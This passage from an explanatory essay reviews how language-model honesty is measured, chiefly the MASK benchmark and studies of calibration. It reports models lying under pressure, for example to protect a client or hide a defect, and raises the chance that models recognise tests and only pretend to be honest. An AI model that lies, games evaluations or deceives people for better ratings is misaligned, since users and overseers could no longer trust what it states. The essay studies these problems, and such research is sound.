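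The new measure also barely distinguishes the model that always states 60% from one that honestly reports 95% and 25%. With 1,000 answers, their expected errors are 0.00024 and 0.00012, and chance variation between tests is larger than that difference. A measure that is truthful in this sense removes one incentive to misreport, but it can't detect misreporting that has another cause, such as an instruction to protect a client's reputation.

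### Testing what models state under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested honesty by checking whether models contradict their own beliefs when a prompt gives them a reason to. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 1,500 examples. Each involves a factual claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

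1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful. It may ask the model to speak for an organisation with something to hide, for example, or to continue a draft that contains falsehoods.
2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, two related questions check that its answers fit together. If the answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
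3. Another language model works out which position each reply takes, and a program compares them.

The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so an example counts as honest if the reply is evasive or the belief is missing. Accuracy is the share of examples where the belief is correct. In one group of examples the prompt supplies the facts, so the model is assumed to know them.

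Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. After removing the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, and its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
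| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 33.4% | 38.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.7% | 42.9% | 32.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 27.2% | 43.5% | 29.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.7% | 48.4% | 30.9% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but to score lower on honesty (−0.60).

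The negative correlation between scale and honesty is the weaker finding, because a model without consistent beliefs can't count as lying. Llama 3.2 1B has an honesty score of 86.9%, the highest in the table, even though it was openly honest in only 13.9% of cases. When Ren and colleagues left out examples where the model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. When they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *The MASK Benchmark*, they write that they are confident honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it declines.

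A model's honesty may depend more on its preferences than on its knowledge. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and hiding a product defect from a client. Models that valued honest outcomes more tended to lie less, with a correlation of about −0.5.

### What MASK leaves out

In some of the apparent lies, the model may just be following instructions. About half of the pressure prompts that request disinformation directly ask for a position that contradicts the model's belief, as do 15% to 25% of the prompts of other types, depending on the type. A user who asks for a false article isn't deceived by it, though its readers might be. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into the scenario and don't test for it. Anthropic, which reused MASK's scenarios in later work on detecting lies, argues that something has gone wrong when a model contradicts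 its neutral answer and then insists on the new one, whether or not we call it lying.

MASK also treats a model's neutral answers as its beliefs, so a model that told the same lie in both settings would count as honest. The test covers false statements but not misleading omissions. It also compares positions, not confidence levels, so it would miss the model that always states 60% confidence when its actual confidence is 95% or 25%.

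Some later models score much higher. On the 500 private examples used for Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 has an honesty score of 95.3% with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.1% with extended reasoning and 72.3% without it, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 44.5%. The top score was 96.1% on Scale AI's *MASK* page in September 2025 and only 96.3% in October 2026, so the test may no longer separate the best models. Scale Labs also reports that evasion and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of responses. If that range applies to Claude Sonnet 4, it was openly honest in roughly 60% to 70% of cases.

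The relation between capability and honesty is less clear in newer models. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 preview of one researcher's work, covers seven newer models. Most still fit the old trend, but two are far more honest than their training compute would predict, and both are at or near the top in accuracy. A forum post titled *Smarter models lie less* finds a weak trend opposite to Ren and colleagues' result. Its author warns that very capable models might recognise the fictional scenarios and pretend to be honest. Developers may also now train specifically against this kind of lying, which could explain the conflicting trends.

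An ordinary calibration test consists of neutral questions, much like the ones MASK uses to find out what a model believes. It therefore would not distinguish a model that keeps to its beliefs under pressure from one that abandons them.

### How far calibration is evidence of honesty

Lin and colleagues accept that a calibrated model can be dishonest, but they argue that if GPT-3 is well calibrated on diverse questions after fine-tuning, it probably isn't misrepresenting its confidence. Diverse questions rule out crude strategies. The model that always states 60% has an ECE of 0 overall, but if testers can separate its easy questions from its hard ones, its ECE is 0.35 on each set. GPT-3 also couldn't have got its numbers by imitating people, because its strengths in arithmetic are so different from theirs.

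Lin and colleagues offered further evidence that GPT-3's output reflected information already in the model. They trained a simple classifier on GPT-3's embeddings of addition and subtraction questions and answers. On multiplication and division, the classifier had a better Brier score than their statistical model based on surface features such as the number of digits (0.140 against 0.177), but on questions with several correct answers it did slightly worse (0.312 against 0.297).

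The experiment doesn't rule out copying either. Its training labels were GPT-3's success rates on each type of question, so they worked like the outside forecaster in the earlier example. GPT-3 learned to reproduce them, and good calibration can't show whether it also came to believe them. The questions were all arithmetic, and none gave the model a reason to lie. The argument makes constant misreporting of confidence less likely, but it gives little reason to rule out rare or strategic lies.

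Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. Under that definition, a well-calibrated model is honest in one respect but may be dishonest in others, so much of the disagreement with the narrower definitions is about what the word means. They also list deception as a limitation of their study, since a model might learn to deceive people to earn better ratings from them.

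Their more substantial point is that a model has to know how reliable it is before it can report this accurately. A model that gives calibrated answers to questions about what it knows must have some of this knowledge. Calibration on such questions is therefore good evidence of an ability that useful honesty requires, but a model with that ability can still misreport how reliable it is.

Calibration also limits how often a model can state confident falsehoods. If a model is calibrated at 99%, at most 1% of the answers it gives with that confidence are false, whatever the reason. For someone who relies on thousands of routine answers, this limit may matter more than what the model believes. The limit is much less reassuring when a single false answer could do great harm.

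Lin and colleagues trained calibration but didn't test whether this made models lie less. Ren and colleagues tried two ways to reduce lying in Llama 2 models, neither of which trained calibration. Instructing the models to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 for the 13-billion one. Training the models' activations to resemble those produced by honest prompts raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

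A direct test would run MASK on the same model before and after calibration training, and ask for a confidence with each answer. Suppose the model gives 95% confidence to "the product is safe" under pressure and 95% to "the product is unsafe" when asked neutrally. If its belief hasn't changed, at least one of those numbers doesn't match it. If the calibration training carried over to the pressured setting, the model might still repeat the false claim, but it would give the claim about 5% confidence.
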